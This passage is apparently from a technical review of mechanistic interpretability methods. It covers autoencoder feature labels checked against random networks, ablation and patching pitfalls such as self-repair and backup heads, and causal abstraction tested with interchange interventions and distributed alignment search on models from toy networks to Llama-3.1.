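A label can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of the models with random weights, using either weights drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones or the weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

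To score a feature's label, the researchers marked words in a passage and asked another language model to judge, from the label, whether the feature fires on the marked words. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

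The probable explanation is that many features of the random networks just detect a word. A network with random weights, unlike the control, still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so a feature can fire reliably on that word and have a label that is easy to verify. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models the features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The average label score therefore did not reflect a difference between the features found in the trained and random models.

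Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks, and they mention work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. But their results mean that a high average score is weak evidence of learned computation unless it is compared with the score for a random network.

### Features that change with the autoencoder

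Different autoencoders find different features even in the same trained network. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, that all reconstructed the activations of the same layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement meant that the feature supplied information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature mostly duplicated something already there.

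They found that they could roughly predict the outcome from cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. By this standard, 43 percent of the features in one autoencoder (657 of 1,536) had no close match in the one with 768 features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give the share of missing features as about one-third. Any such figure depends on the threshold and the two autoencoders being compared.

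One of the new features fired on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one, so the smaller one had lost information specific to those inputs.

However, Leask and colleagues found that many features in a larger autoencoder break down into simpler parts, so it is not simply a more complete version of a smaller one. They trained a further autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein combined parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the matching feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. But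 the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was far from exact. The study also covered just two language models and no very large autoencoders.

The training text also affects which features are found. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations from chats, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. The subspaces that features occupy may be more stable than the features themselves. Hu and colleagues cite work in which these subspaces were reproducible even though individual features varied between autoencoders. For now, a statement such as "GPT-2 has an Einstein feature" is incomplete unless it specifies the autoencoder and the text that produced the feature.

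### Groupings as a source of hypotheses

Groupings still help researchers decide which of a network's countless directions to test, and some of the hypotheses they suggest hold up. Hu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Bau and colleagues that found units with a recognizable meaning and showed that manipulating them affected the model's behavior. Lee and colleagues describe a project that trained autoencoders on code, boosted learned features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and improved a model's performance on problems that required such expressions. They add that these manipulations can work on some inputs and fail on others, so one success doesn't establish what a feature does.

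A grouping is most useful when its shape suggests a specific experiment. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work on GPT-2 in which a cluster of autoencoder features arranges the days of the week in a ring. The ring shows which days have similar activations, and it also suggests that the network might count days by moving around the ring. If so, replacing Monday's position with Wednesday's should change the network's answer to "Which day is two days after Monday?" from Wednesday to Friday.

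## The size of a change: why a large effect does not name a role

The weekday experiment would succeed only if the network's answer was Friday. In many other experiments, researchers report only the size of a change. This can be how far a component's activation moves between two conditions, such as two inputs or two stages of training, or how far the network's output moves when an experimenter alters the component. Either can be large while the other is zero.

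### Large changes in activation

Suppose a network holds i+j and k in a pair of units. On the input (i,j,k) = (1,3,5), the pair is (4,5), and the next layer adds the two values with weights (1,1) to get 9. Suppose further training then rotates both the activations and the weights by 90 degrees, so that the pair becomes (−5,4) and the weights become (−1,1). The output is still 9, but the activation vector has moved by 9.1, more than its original length of 6.4.

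Real networks may differ in a similar way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would have. After a single rotation of those activations, it did almost as well as on the original copy. McCann reports the same pattern between checkpoints of one training run, so a large difference between two checkpoints may reflect little more than a change of coordinates.

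Activations can also vary a lot from input to input without that variation mattering much. In *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, Li, Shang and Luo (2026) studied transformers with an added controller that sets a "gate" for every layer and token, which scales how much that layer contributes. The gates varied across inputs and tokens. To test whether the models relied on this variation, the researchers switched off the controller and fixed each layer's gate at its average on separate text. In seven small models, the fixed gates kept 98.7 percent of the advantage that the original gates had over a single average gate for the whole network.

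Li and colleagues ran a similar test on MUDDPythia, a public model that computes varying coefficients for mixing the outputs of different layers. Giving each input the coefficients from another input raised the model's average prediction error (its negative log-likelihood) by 1.91, and shuffling them among tokens raised it by 2.96. The coefficients vary in both kinds of model, so Li and colleagues had to intervene to find that only MUDDPythia depends heavily on which input and token the coefficients came from.

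### The replacement value can reverse a ranking

The effect of an ablation or a patch is a difference in an output score, so it depends on which score is used and on the replacement value, as well as on the component.

One version of the adding network outputs (i+j)+k+100, where the 100 comes from a unit whose value is the same for every input. On (1,3,5) the output is 109. The table shows how far the output moves when an experimenter replaces each unit's value in one of three ways.

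| Unit | Value on (1,3,5) | Value on (4,5,6) | Set to zero | Set to the average of the two inputs | Set to its value from (4,5,6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i+j | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| k | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Setting each unit to zero ranks the constant unit first and the i+j unit last, and swapping in values from the other input reverses the order. Both rankings are correct. Setting a unit to zero tests whether the output depends on the unit being at its usual level, while swapping in a value from another input tests whether the output depends on what differs between the inputs. The first ranking would mislead a researcher who wants to know where the network adds i and j.

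In their study of indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues avoided setting components' outputs to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. They also found that using zeros gave noisy results. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

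An average also has to come from suitable inputs. Every prompt in the name task repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages from prompts with three unrelated names.

The choice of score determines which changes count. Wang and colleagues used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. A head that raises both logits equally has no effect on this score, even if it makes the model much more likely to say a name. The sign of a change also matters. Replacing the direct contributions of two heads raised the score considerably, because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculate that they help the model to hedge.

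### Silencing a region of the brain

The constant unit has a rough counterpart in the zebra finch experiment that Hu and colleagues cite. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that briefly silencing a region called Nif disrupted the birds' song, but destroying it did no lasting harm. Similarly, temporarily inactivating the motor cortex in rats severely degraded a learned movement, but the movement recovered by itself after a permanent lesion.

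In the birds, they traced the discrepancy to HVC, a song control region downstream of Nif. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC's activity. After a permanent lesion of Nif, both HVC's activity and the song returned to normal within days. The pace of recovery is consistent with HVC neurons readjusting their activity once the usual input is gone.

A trained network can't recover in this way because its weights stay fixed during the experiment. If an ablation pushes later layers outside their normal range, it will do so in every run, so the researcher won't see a different result that might raise suspicion.

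The effect of a brain lesion can also be too small to show that the damaged structure contributes to a behavior. *Methods matter*, a review of interference techniques in animals, describes two structures in the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who tested them only one at a time could conclude that neither was needed.

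### Two units that hold the same sum

The adding network can have this problem too. Suppose two units both hold i+j, and the output is the larger of the two, plus k, plus 100. On (1,3,5) the output is 109. Setting either unit to zero leaves it at 109, because the other unit still holds 4. Setting both to zero lowers it to 105.

Mueller argues that researchers will systematically miss such components because of the theory of causation behind most interventions. In this theory, an effect depends on a cause only if it would not have happened without that cause. When two causes are each sufficient, the effect still happens if just one is removed, so by this definition it depends on neither.

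Wang and colleagues identified the three Name Mover Heads in an experiment that prevented other heads from responding. When they removed all three and let the rest of the network respond, the score fell by only 5 percent because other heads made up for the loss. They picked out the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the removal and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

Before the removal, four of these eight heads closely resembled Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favored the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The blocks of neurons between the attention layers were also somewhat redundant. The model still did well when Wang and colleagues removed any single block except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed every block after the first.

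Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether a list of components is complete. The 26 heads in the full account reach 87 percent of the model's score when the researchers ablate all the others. A smaller set without the backup or negative heads comes even closer to the full score, so this test can't detect that the backups are missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added another, which they call completeness. If C is the proposed set of heads, M the whole model and F the average score, then

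|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every group of heads K in C. The smaller set failed when K was the Name Movers, because the whole model still had its backups. The 26 heads passed when K was a random group or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found groups for which the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original score, and most of these groups had no obvious interpretation.

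### How networks compensate for an ablation

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for such behavior, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

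One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held at its normal value. The total effect is the change in that score when an experimenter ablates the layer and later layers respond. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also damage whatever depends on it.

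This happened because later layers changed their contributions. In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, which had promoted the preferred token, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower that token's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

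McGrath and colleagues show how a total effect can vanish. Suppose a component x normally has the value u and the output is y = x + f, where f is the response of later layers. If f is 0 when x = u and f is u otherwise, then setting x to 0 leaves y at u, which is called self-repair. If f is always −x, then y is 0 whatever the value of x, because later layers cancel its contribution. An experimenter who measured only y would see no effect in either case.

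Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behavior in single heads and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments on several families of models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would recover a head's real importance. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

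Part of this repair happens without any other component taking over. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything else in the stream comes out larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30 percent of the repair. The choice of ablation also affects how often the divisor shrinks. They tested one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank 91 percent of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and every time when they replaced it with zeros.

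Some compensation may be part of how layers normally work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody intervenes. The size of the reversal depends on how much the previous layer contributed. In such a model, ablating a layer would also remove the reversal that normally follows it, so the total effect would be smaller than the direct effect even if no other component replaced the lost function. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so the reversal can't explain its backup heads.

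### Effects that depend on other components

Because components respond to one another, an effect size is partly a fact about the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much. They use pairs of prompts, one original and one altered. "Noising" runs the original prompt and gives one component its value from the altered prompt. "Denoising" runs the altered prompt and gives the component its value from the original. Researchers have often treated the results as two estimates of the same thing, but

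noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction is the extent to which the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

The network with two copies of i+j is an example of this. Suppose the original input is (4,5,6), with an output of 115, and the altered input is (1,3,5), with an output of 109. The table shows the results of patching only one copy.

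| What the output uses | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger copy | 115 − 115 = 0 | 114 − 109 = 5 | −5 |
| The smaller copy | 115 − 110 = 5 | 109 − 109 = 0 | 5 |
| The average of the copies | 115 − 112.5 = 2.5 | 111.5 − 109 = 2.5 | 0 |

The unit holds the same sum in all three rows. A researcher using only noising would call it irrelevant in the first row, and one using only denoising would call it irrelevant in the second.

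Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 small on the name task. One Name Mover Head ranks first of 144 heads by denoising (an effect of 2.58) but only twelfth by noising (0.29). Nine heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, because these heads matter only when other heads are active at the same time.

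How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. When the altered prompts only swapped the two names, the rank correlation was 0.92. With three unrelated names it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it disappears when later layers simply add the contributions.

The same study rechecked the backup heads. Of the four that resemble Name Movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present, so they did not compensate for the missing heads. Other backup heads did compensate when the Name Movers were removed, with one head's effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 and another going from hurting the task to helping it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a different ablation from Wang and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement, but "backup"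 covers more than one kind of behavior.

Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is gone. We could not have predicted this from the separate effect of each head.

Removing units in groups can reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time misses. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) used a synthetic network with built-in redundant pairs. Removing single units was enough to find the critical ones, but finding the redundancy required data from removing pairs. Even with that data, the method did not reliably find units that matter only in combination. The number of tests also grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344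 groups of three.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating every component separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in each activation:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement value − normal value).

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every component. But the estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement value.

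Attribution patching can fail badly when the score is the network's error, which training has pushed close to its minimum. Suppose the adding network's error is the squared distance from the right answer. On (1,3,5) the network is exactly right, so the error and its gradient are both 0. Attribution patching would therefore estimate that zeroing the i+j unit has no effect, when it would actually lower the output by 4 and raise the error to 16.

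McCann compared such estimates with measured effects in five small transformers trained to keep track of nested brackets. The correlation was negative in three of them, and the highest was 0.59. Across the six layers of a Pythia model it was 0.05, though that test used only eight short passages. All the tests measured the network's error, which training minimizes. The estimates may work better for a score that training does not minimize, such as the difference between two names.

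McCann recommends integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over many steps between the replacement value and the normal one. This raised the correlation on the Pythia model to 0.98. But the method's results add up to the measured effect by definition, apart from rounding, so the high correlation confirms only that the calculation was accurate. McCann also used 32 steps and varied one component at a time, which takes more computation than running the ablation.

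### What an effect size can support

Effect sizes are useful for screening. They helped Wang and colleagues choose which of the 144 heads to test for copying. But a screen can wrongly pick out a constant unit or one whose removal disturbs everything downstream, and it can miss a component that has a backup. Running it with more than one replacement value, in both directions, and on groups as well as single components will catch some of these errors. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so removing even a redundant component tends to have some effect.

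An effect size is also evidence that a component is causally relevant, as long as the claim names the intervention. "This head matters to the task" is too vague to check. It would be better to say that replacing this head's output with its output from a prompt with three unrelated names lowers the right name's lead by 0.29 on average over 1,000 prompts, ideally with a confidence interval. Even given that result, the head might be copying the name, directing another head to it, or acting through a pathway that is normally inactive.

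Even the exact size of a change can fit more than one role. In the network that outputs (i+j)+k+100, swapping the i+j unit's value from the run on (4,5,6) into the run on (1,3,5) changes the output from 109 to 114. Another network could compute the same totals by adding i+2k, j−k and 100, and the same swap on its i+2k unit would also change 109 to 114. A swap from the run on (0,4,11) would distinguish the two roles, because the output would stay at 109 if the unit held i+j and rise to 120 if it held i+2k.

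## Performing as a predicted pattern of responses

The swap from (0,4,11) can distinguish the two roles because each hypothesis makes an exact prediction. Researchers can get similar predictions for other components by writing down the algorithm they think the network follows. A component then performs the role of a variable in that algorithm if setting the component has the same effects as setting the variable.

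### Candidate algorithms

A hypothesis of this kind is a candidate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the network that adds three numbers, one candidate is

S = i + j, w = k, total = S + w.

To intervene on S, a researcher replaces its rule with a fixed number and leaves the other rules unchanged. The researcher can work out the result before the experiment because this requires no knowledge of the network.

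A rival candidate computes T = j+k first and then adds i. It gives the same totals but has different variables, so it predicts different responses to interventions.

### An interchange intervention step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a component L plays the role of S. With (1,3,5) as the base input and (4,5,6) as the source, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the source, where S is 4+5 = 9.
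2. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 9. The predicted output is 9+5 = 14.
3. Run the network on the source and record L's activations.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace L's activations with the recorded ones and let everything after L compute as usual.
5. Check whether the network's output is 14.

If L holds j+k instead, its value on the source is 5+6 = 11, so the output after the swap is 1+11 = 12, not 14.

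But one swap is rarely enough. A component that holds only i would also give 12, because 4+3+5 = 12. The table adds a second source, (0,4,11), and its entries depend on the assumption that the rest of the network supplies whatever L does not.

| What L holds | Output after swap from (4,5,6) | Output after swap from (0,4,11) |
|---|---|---|
| i+j | 14 | 9 |
| j+k | 12 | 16 |
| i+k | 13 | 14 |
| i | 12 | 8 |
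| j | 11 | 10 |
| k | 10 | 15 |
| i+j+k | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 9 |

Each row has a different pair of results, although several share one result with another row. A quantity that isn't in the table could still have the same two results as i+j. In their 2021 paper on the adding network, Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every base and every source. If i, j and k are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source to check.

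### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom agree with a simple algorithm on every pair, so researchers report how often they do. For n inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

accuracy = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b; L ← L(s)) = A(b; S ← S(s))],

where b is the base and s is the source. N(b; L ← L(s)) is the network's answer on b when L has its value from s, and A(b; S ← S(s)) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to run, researchers estimate the accuracy from a sample.

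Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and source inputs are always the same, because the swap then changes nothing. It is a harder test when the inputs differ. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can be perfectly accurate on its task and still score imperfectly on this measure.

The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers would match by coincidence. In the adding network with digits from 0 to 9, a unit that holds i+j but has no effect on the output would score 6.7 percent, because the base and the source sometimes have the same i+j. A component that carries the whole total would score 10 percent, because it gives the predicted answer whenever the base and the source have the same k. These scores are low because the adding network has many possible answers,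 whereas a component that does nothing can score around 50 percent if the only answers are yes and no.

### Responses that should not happen

A candidate algorithm also predicts which changes should have no effect, such as the one that gives the 9 in the last column of the first row. Because i+j is 4 on both (0,4,11) and (1,3,5), a swap at L should not change the output. L's activations might be very different on the two inputs, but the algorithm implies that any such difference doesn't affect the answer.

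The algorithm also makes S independent of k. The sources (4,5,6) and (4,5,0) differ only in k, so both swaps should give 14. A component that carries the total would give 15 and 9. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues point out that L may have connections from k, and even activations that correlate with k, without carrying k in the causal sense. The test is whether changing k in the source changes the output after the swap.

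Finally, setting S should not affect w. A researcher can check this by replacing the values of two components in the same run. If L takes its value from (4,5,6) and the component for w takes its value from (0,4,11), the output should be 9+11 = 20. If changing L also disturbed the component for w, or altered how later layers used that component, the output would probably be wrong.

A component whose replacement disrupts everything downstream will fail on the pairs where nothing should change, however large its effect.

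### Translating before or after the intervention

Interchange interventions test for a relation called causal abstraction. An alignment map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. It also translates an intervention on the network, I, into an intervention on the algorithm, τ(I). The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(result of running the network with I) = result of running the algorithm with τ(I)

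for every intervention I that the map can translate. On the left, the researcher intervenes and then translates. On the right, the researcher translates and then intervenes.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a hand-built network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, (A,A,B,B) and (A,B,C,D) are both yes, while (A,B,C,C) is no. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

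P = (a = b), Q = (c = d), answer = (P = Q).

A simplified version of the network, in which every object is 0 or 1, has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a−b), h₂ = max(0, b−a), h₃ = max(0, c−d), h₄ = max(0, d−c).

Its output is

y = max(0, |(h₁+h₂) − (h₃+h₄)| − 0.99(h₁+h₂+h₃+h₄)).

The alignment map translates h₁ and h₂ as "P is true" when they are equal and "P is false" otherwise. It does the same for Q with h₃ and h₄, and it translates y as "yes" when y is 0 and "no" when y is positive.

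On the base (1,1,0,1), the hidden units are (0,0,0,1) and y is 0.01, so the answer is no. On the source (0,1,0,0), the first two hidden units are (0,1). Copying these into the base run changes the hidden units to (0,1,0,1) and y to 0, so the answer becomes yes. This result translates to "P false, Q false, yes". The researcher can instead translate the intervention first, as "set P to false", and then run the algorithm on the base. Q is already false there, so the algorithm also answers yes.

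Copying (1,0) into the first two units would give the same answer, because (1,0) also means "P is false". The map therefore doesn't record which object in a pair is larger, which is legitimate only because that difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. An alignment map can simplify a network by leaving out units, by grouping several units into one variable, or by treating different activations as the same value.

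The version in *Causal Abstraction* uses three shapes instead of zeros and ones, which gives 81 possible inputs. A complete test takes 6,561 swaps for each of the two variables and another 531,441 in which P and Q come from separate sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Testing every swap is possible only because the network is tiny.

### Variables spread over several neurons

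In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. We have no reason to expect this in a trained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a test can fail simply because the researcher looked at single neurons.

Their example is a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. It has two hidden units:

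h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The answer is yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The network is always right. The obvious hypothesis is that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should have the same effect as changing the first input to 1, so the answer should become yes. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still no.

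The hypothesis is right about the variables but wrong about where they are. The weights into the hidden units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate, and reapplies the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer changes to yes.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. If R is the rotation and h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and the source, the new activations are

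h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s)),

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps all the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the coordinates that belong to no variable as a subspace for activity with no effect on behavior.

To find R, researchers compute the algorithm's answer after a swap for many pairs of inputs, make the same swaps in the network, and use gradient descent to adjust R until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

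The search can find variables that no group of neurons isolates. It also changes what a high score means, because the algorithm's predictions are the training labels. A fair test needs input pairs that the search did not use. It also needs limits on the alignment map, because without them the match can become meaningless.

### Equality relations and word identities

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. It represented each object as a random vector and solved the task perfectly, even with new objects. They compared three algorithms, all of which would give the right answers. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second computes this only for the left pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons until the end.

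The table shows interchange intervention accuracies for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using the largest subspaces tested at that size. Because the answers are yes or no, chance accuracy is about 0.50.

| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
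| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, two subspaces respond exactly as the two equality variables should. A search restricted to groups of neurons reached only 0.60. The low scores in the later layers may mean that the network had already combined the two comparisons. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the same pairs of inputs that trained the rotation and are the best of three runs. But that can't easily explain the gap between 1.00 for the equality relations and 0.52 for object identity, because the search had the same advantages in both cases.

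A second experiment, which used a version of BERT, shows why a perfect score needs further checking. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second got a perfect score in layer 9. The researchers then trained a second rotation on the subspace for entailment, which split it into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words and did not encode the relation between them.

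The adding network can have the same problem. A component that stores i and j side by side passes every test for i+j, because replacing both numbers also replaces their sum. A researcher can detect this only by swapping part of the component. If the part that holds i takes its value from (4,5,6), the output is 4+3+5 = 12. A component that holds only the sum has no part that behaves this way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did a similar check on the equality network and found that the subspace for the left pair did not contain the identity of the first object (accuracy was about 0.51).

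They also ran the search on untrained networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. With small hidden layers, the search could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy. They take this as a sign that the search cannot create new behavior from random structure. But the search could raise the accuracy when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Some of a large network's score may therefore come from the number of directions available, which is a reason to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

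### Comparing prices in Alpaca

Later in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether an amount of money falls between two prices. The study found that Alpaca's responses matched an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables: whether the amount is above the lower price, and whether it is below the higher price. The alignment also held when the researchers changed the inputs and instructions.

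Suppose the limits are $2 and $5 and the base amount is $3, so the answer is yes. If the source amount is $1, swapping the lower-limit variable should change the answer to no. If the source amount is $8, the same swap should leave the answer at yes, because $8 is also above the lower limit. Swapping a component that carried the final answer would change the answer to no in both cases.

The study's version of the search, Boundless DAS, learns how many coordinates each variable needs, so researchers no longer have to repeat the whole search for each possible size. It gives every coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the coordinate's value comes from the source.

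Alpaca is now an old model, and the task is simple. The study still matters because it showed that researchers could test whether a general-purpose language model follows an explicit algorithm. Most earlier work had used networks trained for a single task.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when every study chooses its own model, task and candidate algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes these choices. One half tests how well methods find the components that matter for a task. The other half supplies an algorithm and uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how well a method locates the algorithm's variables. The study found that distributed alignment search located variables best, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

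*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, alongside the scores of existing methods. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1, the largest model in the competition, with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the average accuracy across layers as a percentage, with the best layer in parentheses.

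| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector | Nonlinear search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) | 72 (79) |
| Carrying the one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | – |
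| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the right option | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) | 95 (100) |

The city tasks are a good test of whether a method changes responses that should stay the same. The method has to isolate one attribute, so that changing a city's continent changes the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. Swapping the whole activation vector would tend to transfer all the attributes together, which probably explains its low scores on these tasks.

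The "whole vector" column is also a useful baseline. For the letter of the right option, swapping the whole vector reaches 100 percent in the best layer, presumably because the vector already contains the finished answer there. This doesn't show where in the vector the letter is represented. Distributed alignment search also reaches 100 percent, which adds little to the baseline result. Its result for the position of the right option is more informative, because it scores 91 percent in its best layer and the whole vector scores only 68.

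Carrying the one (whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more) was much harder to locate. In Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters, distributed alignment search averaged 31 percent, barely above the 29 percent for the whole vector. On its own, this score could mean either that Gemma-2 adds numbers in some other way or that it represents the variable in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

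Only one team entered the half of the competition about variables, submitting two extensions of distributed alignment search that use nonlinear functions during training. On Llama-3.1, the more flexible version raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 percent and for its continent from 75 to 83 percent. The simpler version did equally well on cities, but for carrying the one it scored 53 percent, below the original method's 54.

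Arad and colleagues warn that the gains may not all reflect variables in the model, and they call for further controls. Nonlinear methods are flexible enough to learn the variable themselves, just as a powerful probe can learn its task. However, the simpler of the new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which counts in their favor.

### What approximate agreement supports

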